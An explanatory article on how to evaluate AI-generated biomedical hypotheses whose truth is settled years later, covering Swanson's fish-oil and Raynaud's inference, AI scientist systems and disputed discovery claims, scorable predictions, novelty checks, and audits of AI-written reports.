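# How to evaluate AI-generated scientific hypotheses when the answer comes years later

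## AI-generated hypotheses and why their truth is known late

A scientific hypothesis is a claim about the world that has not yet been tested. A *hypothesis generator* is any system that proposes such claims, such as a text-mining program that searches the titles of medical papers or a team of AI agents. An *AI scientist* is an AI system that carries out several stages of research, such as proposing hypotheses, planning experiments and analysing the data.

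The *ground truth* about a hypothesis is the best eventual answer to whether it is true. In biomedicine, that answer usually comes from something like a large randomised trial, where chance decides which patients get the treatment, and it can arrive more than a decade after the hypothesis is proposed. Anyone deciding before then whether to fund, test or drop the hypothesis must rely on *early scores*, such as an expert's rating or a result on past data or in a laboratory dish. This difficulty goes back to the 1980s, when an information scientist began to draw medical hypotheses from published papers.

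### Swanson's inference

In 1986 Don Swanson of the University of Chicago, who was not a physician, published a medical hypothesis built entirely from other people's work. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) describes how he did it. One set of papers covered Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict. Patients with it tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Another set covered fish oil, which contains a fatty acid called EPA that reduces both blood thickness and clumping. No article in either set mentioned or cited the other set. Swanson connected the findings and proposed that fish oil might benefit Raynaud's patients.

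His reasoning is now known as the *ABC model*. Some papers link A (Raynaud's) to B (thick blood), and others link B to C (fish oil), so A and C may be linked in a way nobody has noticed. Finding new hypotheses by connecting published facts that no one has yet put together is called *literature-based discovery*, or LBD. Thilakaratne and colleagues describe the ABC step as a simple syllogism, but it is much weaker than one, because A can be associated with B, and B with C, without A being associated with C. Fish oil might thin the blood by too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks. Researchers still have to test any link the model suggests.

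LBD systems search in two modes. In *open discovery* the user supplies only A, and the system has to find both the B terms and the C terms. Cohen, Whitfield and colleagues (2010), in *EpiphaNet*, use the Raynaud's case as their example: a search on the disease turns up a few reports of raised blood viscosity, and a second search, on blood viscosity in articles whose titles never mention Raynaud's, turns up fish oil. In *closed discovery* the user supplies A and C, already suspecting a connection, and the system looks for the B terms that could explain it. (Swanson himself may not have worked in the open mode. According to *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a study of ranking methods, he used it neither for fish oil nor for his later hypothesis about magnesium and migraine.)

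The two modes pose different problems for evaluators because a closed search gives evidence about one pair, while an open search gives a list of candidates. The list can be enormous, since each A has many Bs and each B has many Cs. When the same study ranked the possible hidden links to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate concepts they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th.

### From lists of titles to AI scientists

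Swanson did his early work mostly by hand, using article titles and the words they shared. He and Neil Smalheiser then automated part of it in a program called Arrowsmith. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the program, which took two sets of titles from MEDLINE, a large index of medical papers, listed the terms they shared, and filtered out several thousand uninformative words. Later groups moved from titles to abstracts, and from raw words to standard medical concepts, so a program could treat synonyms as one item and restrict a search to genes, for instance. One of these systems suggested four new diseases that thalidomide might treat. By 2010 Cohen and colleagues were representing each concept as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the concept appears. This let their system connect concepts that no single paper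 mentioned together.

The AI scientists of 2025 and 2026 run on large language models, which can produce a whole argument and a plan for testing it, whereas older programs produced a pair of terms. Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, directs a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and try again. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés asked it how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, a problem his team had worked on for most of a decade. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own unpublished answer at the top. This is the developer's account of one striking case, which is weak evidence of the usual quality of the output. In 2026 *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and on Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that identified a candidate treatment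 for a common cause of blindness. Few systems go from a hypothesis through a test to a revised hypothesis. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, counts nine, and only one of them, a materials-design system that predates large language models, received outside confirmation from physical experiments.

### How a biomedical claim gets settled

A claim like Swanson's can pass through roughly five stages. The first and cheapest is an analysis of existing data, such as checking whether Raynaud's patients who eat a lot of fish have fewer attacks. AI has shortened this kind of work the most. According to Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Co-Scientist and Robin took hours to do reading, refining and data interpretation that would take a research team weeks or months. The next stage is a cell assay, a test on living cells in a dish, which might show whether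 platelets clump less when EPA is present. Cell lines take time to grow, and robots cannot speed that up. An animal study then tests whether the effect still occurs in a whole body, at a dose that does no harm. Automation has barely reached this stage. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder.

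The next stage is testing in patients. A small trial, with perhaps a few dozen patients, can detect a large effect or an obvious harm. A large trial follows enough people for long enough to measure a modest benefit and compare it with the side effects, and it is the usual source of ground truth. The first trial report on fish oil, covering 32 patients, came out in April 1988, about two years after the hypothesis, according to Swanson's *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). Two years is fast, probably because fish oil was already on sale and people were already taking it. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years on average to reach the market, according to MIT Technology Review's *Closing the data loop in AI-driven drug discovery* (2026), and more than 90% of attempts fail, so success at an early stage is weak evidence that a drug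 will succeed in the end.

These figures also leave out the time a hypothesis spends waiting for someone to start testing it. Bekhuis noted in 2006 that, where no other yardstick exists, the evaluation of a hypothesis generator has to wait for experimenters "who happen to find the results interesting". According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), scientists are unlikely to spend money on testing AI-generated hypotheses without good reason to expect a finding. A hypothesis therefore needs some early score to be chosen for the test that would settle it. Many will never be tested, so their ground truth will remain unknown.

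In mathematics, an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) points out that in mathematics and program search, a system can verify a candidate with negligible effort, often as soon as it has produced it. The system can therefore generate a huge number of candidates, score them all, keep the best and repeat. This strategy is crude but very effective, and methods like it have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, so a system that could run through a million candidates in mathematics may get only a handful of results in a year. Each result is also only partly informative, since a negative cell assay may mean that the hypothesis is false or just that the test used the wrong cells.

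### The growing backlog

If ideas become easier to produce but not easier to test, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Respondents who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, but 46% of them spent more than a quarter of the saved time verifying the AI's output. This share was highest in the health and life sciences.

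The direction of these results is believable, but the sizes deserve some caution because the scientists were reporting on themselves and came from online panels, which Hall notes may have drawn in too many frequent AI users. A growing backlog could hold many good ideas that deserve more laboratory time, or mostly plausible-sounding filler. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Their quality makes a large difference to a funder, because more laboratories would help test good ideas, but better early scores would be needed to screen out filler.

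### Why late truth differs from superhuman skill

AI safety researchers have long worked on a related problem called *scalable oversight*, which is how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot readily judge for themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to make effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models, since a person cannot evaluate everything a system does. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, similarly traces the problem to the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what the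 systems do, but does not list the delay before an answer can be checked.

The delay in learning whether a hypothesis is true should count as a difficulty of its own. The best rheumatologists of 1986 could have understood Swanson's argument and read every paper he cited, but they still could not have said whether fish oil helps Raynaud's patients, because no controlled trial had tested it on them. Conversely, a machine-written proof can be too long for any mathematician to follow comfortably, while Lean confirms it at once. Money helps with the cost problem that Amodei and colleagues described, since a richer laboratory can pay for more evaluations. It helps less with delay, because a disease that takes ten years to develop takes ten years in a well-funded trial too.

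The difference affects which remedies one can test. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on hard tasks than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. The researchers could measure this improvement only because the questions had known answers. Had the questions been about untested drugs, nobody could have told for years whether the participants had become more accurate or merely more confident.

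### Precision, recall and base rate

Scoring a hypothesis generator involves three quantities, defined here with an invented example. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 possible links between drugs and diseases, of which 50 are real. The *base rate*, the chance that a link drawn from the pool is real before considering any evidence about it, is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. A system proposes 40 of the links, and 10 of them are real. Its *precision*, the share of its proposals that are real, is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Its *recall*, the share of the real links that it proposed, is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

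Whether 25% is any good depends on the base rate. Forty links picked at random would have included about two real ones, so the system did five times better than chance. Now give the same system a harder pool, with only 5 real links among the 1,000, and let it be just as discerning as before: it still proposes 20% of the real links and about 3% of the false ones. It will propose one real link and about 31 false ones, and its precision falls to roughly 3%. In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of false claims that the system proposes, then

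precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When true claims are rare, the result depends mainly on f. Most of the proposals a laboratory tests will then fail, even if the system does far better than guessing.

The example gave all the answers in advance, but when a funder has to decide, nobody knows which 10 of the 40 proposals are real. Testing a random sample would give an estimate of precision, though it would take some laboratory work and time. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires a count of every true link in the pool, including those that no person or system has proposed. Experiments on the system's own proposals cannot supply that count, which is one reason evaluators so often go back to old literature and use later papers in place of the missing list.

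## Writing the hypothesis down and checking that it is new

To measure a system's precision, someone has to decide which of its proposals turned out to be true. With a vague proposal, that can be impossible even after the results are in. For example, a trial of the hypothesis "fish oil may help Raynaud's" might find that patients on fish oil can hold their hands in cold water for longer before an attack starts, but record as many attacks a week as before. The hypothesis would be correct if "help" means "make the blood vessels less sensitive to cold", but wrong if it means "reduce the number of attacks". The people who built the system would prefer the favourable reading, and nothing in the sentence rules it out. The word "may" makes matters worse, because no result can contradict it.

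### A claim that can be scored

The remedy is to specify exactly what the hypothesis predicts before anyone has the data. In 1986, a scorable version of Swanson's hypothesis might have read, "In adults with primary Raynaud's, 12 weeks of fish oil will cut weekly attacks by at least 25% compared with olive oil." The full entry, with invented numbers, would look like this.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
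| Entities | Fish oil capsules supplying 4 grams of EPA a day; Raynaud's attacks, as patients record them in a daily diary |
| Population | Adults with primary Raynaud's who have at least five attacks a week in winter |
| Comparator | Olive oil in identical capsules |
| Direction and size | At least 25% fewer attacks a week, averaged over 12 winter weeks |
| Deciding test | The first published randomised, double-blind trial with at least 300 patients |
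| Deadline | 31 December 1996 |
| What counts against it | A 95% confidence interval that lies wholly below a 25% reduction |
| Probability | 15% that such a trial reports by the deadline; 20% that the claim passes if it does |

Raynaud's is either primary, meaning it occurs on its own, or secondary to another disease such as scleroderma, which damages the blood vessels themselves. Specifying the type matters because fish oil could easily help one group of patients and not the other. The comparator matters because attacks become rarer as the weather warms, so patients who start taking capsules in January will probably be better by April whatever the capsules contain. Committing in advance to judge the hypothesis by the first trial that qualifies stops anyone from waiting for a favourable one.

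The minimum of 300 patients comes from a rough calculation. Suppose patients average ten attacks a week, with a standard deviation of eight. With n patients in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 1.96 × 8 × √(2/n) attacks a week. With 150 in each group, the margin is 1.8 attacks, small enough to tell a reduction of 2.5 attacks (25%) from no reduction. The 32 patients of the first real trial would make two groups of 16 and give a margin of 5.5 attacks, which is too wide for the result to count much for or against the claim.

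The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The trial confirms the claim if the measured reduction is at least 25% and the interval excludes zero. It refutes the claim if the whole interval lies below 25%. An evaluator should record any other result as unresolved. In a large enough trial, a real reduction of 10% would refute this claim, even though some patients would value it. The simplest solution is to record a second claim, that there is any reduction at all, with its own probability.

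The entry has two probabilities because many hypotheses are never tested. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, a 3% chance of confirmation by the deadline. That figure is low mostly because the trial is unlikely to get funding, but a reader who saw it alone would think fish oil almost certainly does not work.

Once claims resolve, an evaluator can score the probabilities with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a confirmed claim and 0 for a refuted one. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the claim fails and 0.64 if it passes. If the true chance is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is

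q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = q, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. A single score means very little, but an average over a hundred claims can show whether a system's 20% claims come true about 20% of the time.

A system can still build a good record with safe claims. "EPA will change at least one property of the blood" would almost certainly come true, and no one needs to test it. A language model can draft an entry like the one above in seconds, but a person should check that it still contains the idea that made the hypothesis interesting.

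### A record that nobody can alter

The claim then needs a date that its author cannot change. Publication provides one. Anyone can look up Swanson's 1986 article and see what he proposed before the first trial. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework is faster, and keeps a time-stamped copy that the author cannot edit. A company that wants to keep its idea secret can instead publish a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file using a method such as SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. When the company releases the file years later, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text existed on the day the hash was published.

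A hash does not reveal how many other claims a developer recorded, so a developer could hash 1,000 hypotheses separately and later release only the ten that came true. The evaluator should ask for one record of everything the system produced in a run, in its original ranking, including the claims that look silly. The same file should contain the model's version, the prompt, any documents that people supplied and the searches the system ran. Without these, it is very hard to work out later where an idea came from.

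### New to whom?

A claim is *new to the model* if it was in neither the model's training data nor anything its users gave it. It is *new to the literature* if no public document states it, and *new to the specialists* if the people who work on the problem have not thought of it. A claim is often new in one of these senses but not another. A whole laboratory may know an idea that has never been published, and an old patent may contain one that no living specialist has thought of.

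Which of these matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to pay for a trial mainly needs to know whether anyone has already run one. An idea that has sat untested in a patent for 40 years may still deserve the money. Someone judging the system needs to know whether it worked the idea out or repeated it. (Newness is also no sign of truth. If a simple idea in a crowded field has never appeared in print, one possible reason is that several people tried it and it failed.)

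A reasonable check has five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Search for the claim under every name its parts have had. Raynaud's appears in papers as a disease, a phenomenon, a syndrome and "digital vasospasm". Fish oil may appear as EPA, eicosapentaenoic acid, omega-3 fatty acids, cod liver oil or a brand name.
2. Search outside the journals, in preprints, patents, theses, conference abstracts and trial registries. Companies often patent a use for a drug before they publish anything about it, and a failed trial may leave nothing but a registry entry.
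3. Search for the components. For an ABC hypothesis this means looking up A with B and B with C, then reading the closest papers to see how much of the final step they already contain.
4. Ask several specialists, including at least one from a rival group, whether they have heard the idea and who else might have. Ask them for something dated, such as a draft or a grant application, because many ideas seem obvious once somebody else has stated them.
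5. Find out what the model had: the prompt, the attached files, the web pages it read, and whether its developer trains on users' conversations. Material of this kind can also inflate benchmark scores, as leakage. The question applies to people too. Swanson had Raynaud's himself, as Moreau notes in *Literature-based discovery* (2023), so he may have known things about the disease that were in none of his papers.

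A search that finds nothing shows only that the terms used turned up no earlier version of the claim in the databases searched on that date. Three disputes show how much the later steps can add.

### Three discoveries that Kostoff rejected

In 2006 Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt published a paper on a new LBD method and presented three of its results as discoveries. The next year Ronald Kostoff argued in a letter to the same journal that none of the three was a discovery. Moreau thinks Kostoff proved his point, and notes that nobody had questioned the results before the letter, even though Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt had studied them in detail and the journal's reviewers had presumably checked them.

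Such mistakes are easy to make with the usual novelty test in LBD, which treats a pair of terms as new if no indexed paper mentions both. The test misses a paper that uses a synonym, or one that makes the connection in its full text when the program reads only titles and abstracts. It can also wrongly count a pair as known, because two terms can share a record without anyone having proposed a link between them. Moreau found that the Ebola virus and professional burnout occur together in MEDLINE, so a program would count that pair as known. Counting papers can narrow the list, but someone then has to read the papers closest to the hypothesis.

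One defence of the 2006 paper is that people disagree about what counts as a discovery. Moreau suggests that social scientists and biologists may understand the word differently, and a link that a few specialists know can still be news to a doctor in another field. This is a fair defence of a search tool, whose users mostly want to learn things they did not know, but a weaker defence of a claim to have discovered something. Three cases from one paper cannot show how common the problem was in LBD, although they do show that peer review could miss it.

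### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Google DeepMind's account of Co-Scientist centres on a question that José Penadés put to it, and how much credit the system deserves depends on the details of the biology. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Each has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and largely determines which species the phage can infect. Penadés studies stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which sit in bacterial chromosomes and can make their own heads but need tails from phages. His team wanted to know how the same elements had got into quite different species of bacteria. Their unpublished answer, which they had confirmed in the laboratory, was that the heads attach to tails from several kinds of phage, so the elements can enter whichever bacteria those tails fit. Co-Scientist ranked the same answer first.

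Critics pointed to earlier papers. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that Penadés's team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these elements take phage tails, and had given it to Co-Scientist. In 2023 the team believed that the elements took tails only from phages in the same cell. The system had therefore been given most of the answer, and had to drop that restriction and extend the idea to the tails of other phages. Penadés did not really dispute this, telling the magazine that everything was already in print in separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

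He was still impressed, and had even asked Google whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not. If so, the full answer was new to both the model and the literature, though a search for its separate components would have found the largest one immediately. The specialists already knew the answer, so they could check this proposal without the new experiments that Co-Scientist's proposals on leukaemia drugs and liver disease needed.

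Comparing the system's two days with the team's decade is unfair to the team, because the decade included the experiments that proved the answer. The team also wrote the question after they knew the answer, so they may have framed it more helpfully than they could have at the start. The remaining step was small, but the experts had not taken it in 2023, perhaps because of their own assumption. Penadés told the BBC that his team had never considered one of the other four explanations and had begun to work on it. Because that explanation was new to the specialists, nobody could yet say whether it was right.

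### Anthropic, Mestre and the phage repeats

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced a find in the DNA of unusually large "jumbo" phages. The gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, was next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, which the company named ART.

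*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that began with one instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report. The agent thus did part of a novelty check itself, but a literature search cannot find unpublished work.

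Anthropic claimed less than its headline might suggest. The company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner protein (Recul, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*, 2026).

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had come across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team had already known about the repeats for more than a year. His account appears in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on a *New York Times* story by Carl Zimmer. The team had published none of this, but they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.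 He told the *Times* that the real issue was whether Claude had reasoned its way to the result or had drawn partly on his team's work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*.

Anthropic denied this in a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes. The company said that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. Recul reports that by October Mestre had told CNN he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies.

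Anthropic's documents partly support his point about human direction. According to the post, the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But as Bot Mutiny points out, the technical report describes a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". This doesn't contradict the claim that an agent noticed the repeats unaided, since that happened in the first phase, but "autonomously discovered" is a generous description of the whole project.

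Whether Claude learned from Mestre's conversations is harder to check from outside. Anthropic's policy does allow training on some chats. In August 2025 the company began letting users of its consumer plans, but not business accounts, choose whether it could use their data to improve Claude (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). It may also use conversations flagged for a safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team (*Is my data used for model training?*, 2026). Whether the policy allowed training on Mestre's conversations therefore depends on his plan and settings, among other things. The denial, however, rules out training on any user transcripts, including those of people who had agreed to it. It would help if Anthropic stated whether the denial covers every Claude model or only Mythos 5, the one that ran the search.

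The company also has evidence about how the agent reached its result. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and it traces this behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that the model saw the pattern, though something in its training may still have made it more inclined to look there. Independent discovery remains entirely plausible, since any careful reader could find the repeats in the phage DNA, and Mestre's team had found them without Claude's agents.

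Outsiders could settle more of this dispute than the two sides have so far. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account, so dated copies should exist, and a neutral biologist could compare them with the preprint. An auditor with access to Anthropic's training data could search it for "jumbotron" near "reverse transcriptase", a combination that hardly anyone outside his team would have written. Outsiders could also ask Mythos 5, with its search tools switched off, what lies beside this enzyme in jumbo phages. A correct answer would be informative if the model's training data ended before the announcement, but a wrong one would mean little, because models fail to recall much of what they were trained on.

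ART's main features seem to be new to the literature for now, as neither Mestre nor Anthropic has pointed to a publication that describes them, but specialists probably already knew about them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times* that "many of us know about these systems", though he may have meant the enzymes and not the repeats. Asking a few people like Mestre and Shipman before the announcement would very likely have revealed the overlap, though Anthropic would have had to give up some secrecy.

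The dispute over who saw the repeats first has no bearing on their function, which is still unknown. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the array supplies distinct RNAs that direct the enzyme, but Constantin notes that the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active. A scorable version of the hypothesis might read, "By the end of 2028, a laboratory outside Anthropic will publish an experiment in which the ART enzyme copies the array's RNA into DNA inside an infected bacterium, and disabling the enzyme stops the copying." If a laboratory runs that experiment with an intact enzyme and finds the array's RNA but no DNA copied from it, the result should count against the claim.

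## Checking the argument and evidence behind a hypothesis

A precise, dated record of a hypothesis lets evaluators score it later, but it is not a reason to believe the hypothesis now. The reasons are in the accompanying argument, and an evaluator can check much of it within days. In 1986, anyone with access to a medical library could check whether Swanson's sources reported what he said they did.

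### Splitting the argument into parts

Most arguments for a biomedical hypothesis consist of cited facts, data analyses and inferential steps. A *cited fact* is a published result. To check it, the evaluator finds the result in the full text of the paper and notes whom the researchers studied, what dose they gave and what they measured. A *data analysis* is a result that the hypothesis generator computed. Ideally someone else repeats it from the raw data with their own code, because rerunning the original code would repeat any bugs in it. An *inferential step* joins other parts of the argument and often has no source of its own. The evaluator has to ask whether the results it joins concern the same tissue, a similar dose and the same direction of effect, and whether there is evidence that one thing causes the other.

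Swanson's argument contains no data analysis, since he worked from papers. It splits like this:

| Part of the argument | Type | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fish oil makes platelets clump less | Cited fact | Who took it, how much, and whether the test was in a tube or in the body |
| Fish oil makes blood thinner | Cited fact | Whether the study measured whole blood |
| Raynaud's patients have thick blood and platelets that clump easily | Cited fact | Whether the study included healthy people for comparison |
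| Fish oil acts on patients' blood as it does on other people's | Inferential step | Any measurements in patients |
| Thick blood or clumping platelets help to cause attacks | Inferential step | Whether changing the blood in some other way changes the attacks |
| The change is large enough to matter | Inferential step | The size of each effect at a dose people can tolerate |

Writing out the inferential steps is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because authors tend to leave them unstated. For example, "Fish oil thins the blood, and Raynaud's patients have thick blood" covers only two rows of the table, even though it sounds like a complete argument.

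### The fish-oil chain, link by link

The effect on platelets has the best support. In *Platelet-membrane fatty acids, platelet aggregation, and thromboxane formation during a mackerel diet*, men who ate a lot of mackerel had platelets that clumped less when researchers added a low dose of collagen, a protein that sets off clotting at a wound. The platelets also made less thromboxane, a substance that makes platelets clump and blood vessels narrow. The likely reason is that EPA from the fish had replaced some of the arachidonic acid that platelets use to make thromboxane.

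The direction of the effect is right, and later trials of fish oil in healthy people mostly agree. But the researchers used platelet-rich plasma, which is blood without most of its red cells. Red cells are the main reason blood is thick, so the result cannot support the claim that fish oil thins whole blood, although a careless summary could easily cite it for that claim too. The change seen in a test tube may also matter little in the body, since surgical patients who take fish oil do not seem to bleed more than others.

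On the Raynaud's side, Sandhagen, Wegener and Hagg (1984), in *Blood Viscosity, Finger Systolic Pressure and Effect of Dazoxiben Treatment*, measured blood thickness and finger blood pressure in ten patients with primary Raynaud's, before and after a double-blind trial of dazoxiben, a drug that inhibits thromboxane. Ten patients are too few to establish how thick patients' blood usually is. A drug trial of this kind is more useful for checking whether thromboxane helps to cause the attacks. If blocking thromboxane with a drug did nothing for patients' fingers, fish oil would be less likely to help by the same route. (A failure in ten patients would be weak evidence, though, since so small a trial can easily miss a moderate benefit.)

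A rough calculation can test whether thinner blood would be enough to stop attacks. Flow through a narrow tube is proportional to r⁴/η, where r is the tube's radius and η is the fluid's viscosity, or thickness. Assuming fish oil cut viscosity by 10%, flow would rise by about 11%. If an attack then narrowed a vessel to half its radius, flow would fall by 93% instead of 94%. Blood does not follow this law exactly, especially when it is cold and barely moving, but thinning it still seems unlikely to stop attacks by itself. Reducing thromboxane might do more, because thromboxane narrows the vessels, and radius affects flow far more than viscosity does. An evaluator who did this calculation in 1986 would have put more weight on the platelet route.

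### True links and a false conclusion

An argument can fail even when every fact it cites is correct. Imagine 100 Raynaud's patients, 50 with thick blood and 50 with normal blood, and suppose fish oil thins the blood of only the 50 with normal blood. On average, these patients have thicker blood than healthy people, and fish oil thins their blood, but it doesn't help any of the patients whose blood is thick.

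Correlations have the same weakness. If A and B have correlation r₁, and B and C have correlation r₂, the correlation between A and C can be as low as

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If r₁ = r₂ = 0.5, the lowest possible correlation between A and C is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so A and C can be clearly negatively related even when both links are moderately positive. With two positive links, the correlation between A and C is certain to be positive only when r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1, for example when both correlations exceed about 0.71. Links in biology are often weaker than that, and even a strong correlation would not show that giving people C changes A.

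Testing the whole chain requires measurements in patients, which reading papers about platelets cannot replace. The trial in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* gave patients either 12 fish-oil capsules a day, containing 3.96 grams of EPA and 2.64 grams of a related fatty acid, DHA, or the same number of olive-oil capsules. The researchers measured blood pressure and flow in the patients' fingers in water as cold as 10°C. Everyone took olive oil from week 12 to week 17, which would help show whether any benefit wore off.

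### An audit of 102 statements

Kosmos is an AI scientist from Edison Scientific, a company closely tied to FutureHouse, the nonprofit behind Robin. The user supplies a dataset and a research goal, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching papers and proposing hypotheses. It writes reports in which each statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, checked the accuracy of the reports using 102 statements from three of them. They sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or a *synthesis* that interprets the two together. Expert scientists marked each statement as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or the citations, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves. An expert could first answer "unsure", but the team then clarified any badly worded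 statement and asked for a definite verdict. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The gap between synthesis and the other types is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With only 19 synthesis statements, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%, and errors in the same report may be related, which would widen it. The developer also chose the reports. The abstract calls the evaluators independent, though the paper credits several of its own authors with evaluating Kosmos's output. Because the experts did not see the citations, they tested only whether a statement had support somewhere, which is an easier standard to meet than support from the cited paper,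 so someone still has to check the cited papers.

An evaluator with limited time should start with the synthesis statements, because about 42% of them failed and a hypothesis is itself usually a synthesis. Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it needs two analyses, one cited fact and one synthesis, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.855² × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 35%. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones, which would affect synthesis most.

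### Rerunning an analysis

Repeating an analysis can confirm a number without showing that it means anything. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) therefore tests three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation against the results that random genes would give.

One hypothesis was that cells with higher activity in certain DNA-damage genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps control the response to damaged DNA. The mechanism is plausible, but across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40, opposite to the predicted direction, and 76% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the hypothesis as false. "Unsupported" would be fairer, because four cell lines are too few to show much either way. They can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

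Another hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how 16 breast cancer cell lines respond to radiation. On its own, OGT predicted the response no better than an ordinary gene. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which only 0.39% of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but Kosmos had selected it from the same data used to test it. If the dataset covers about 20,000 genes, roughly 78 of them would do as well, so a search would almost certainly find one. New cell lines would provide a much better test.

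The remaining hypothesis was that a 12-gene score could predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. The score ranked 248 patients by risk better than about 98% of random 12-gene scores did, but 37% of the random scores showed a difference in risk at least as large as the one it showed. Nusrat and Nusrat called this result uncertain, which seems right.

A rerun also cannot reveal that the original data were bad. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an error could spread. Stray RNA contaminates a sample, so a gene looks unusually active in one group of cells. An agent accepts the gene as a marker for that group, then proposes that it drives the cells' behaviour, and a laboratory spends months on the wrong gene. Repeating the calculation on the same contaminated data would produce the same marker.

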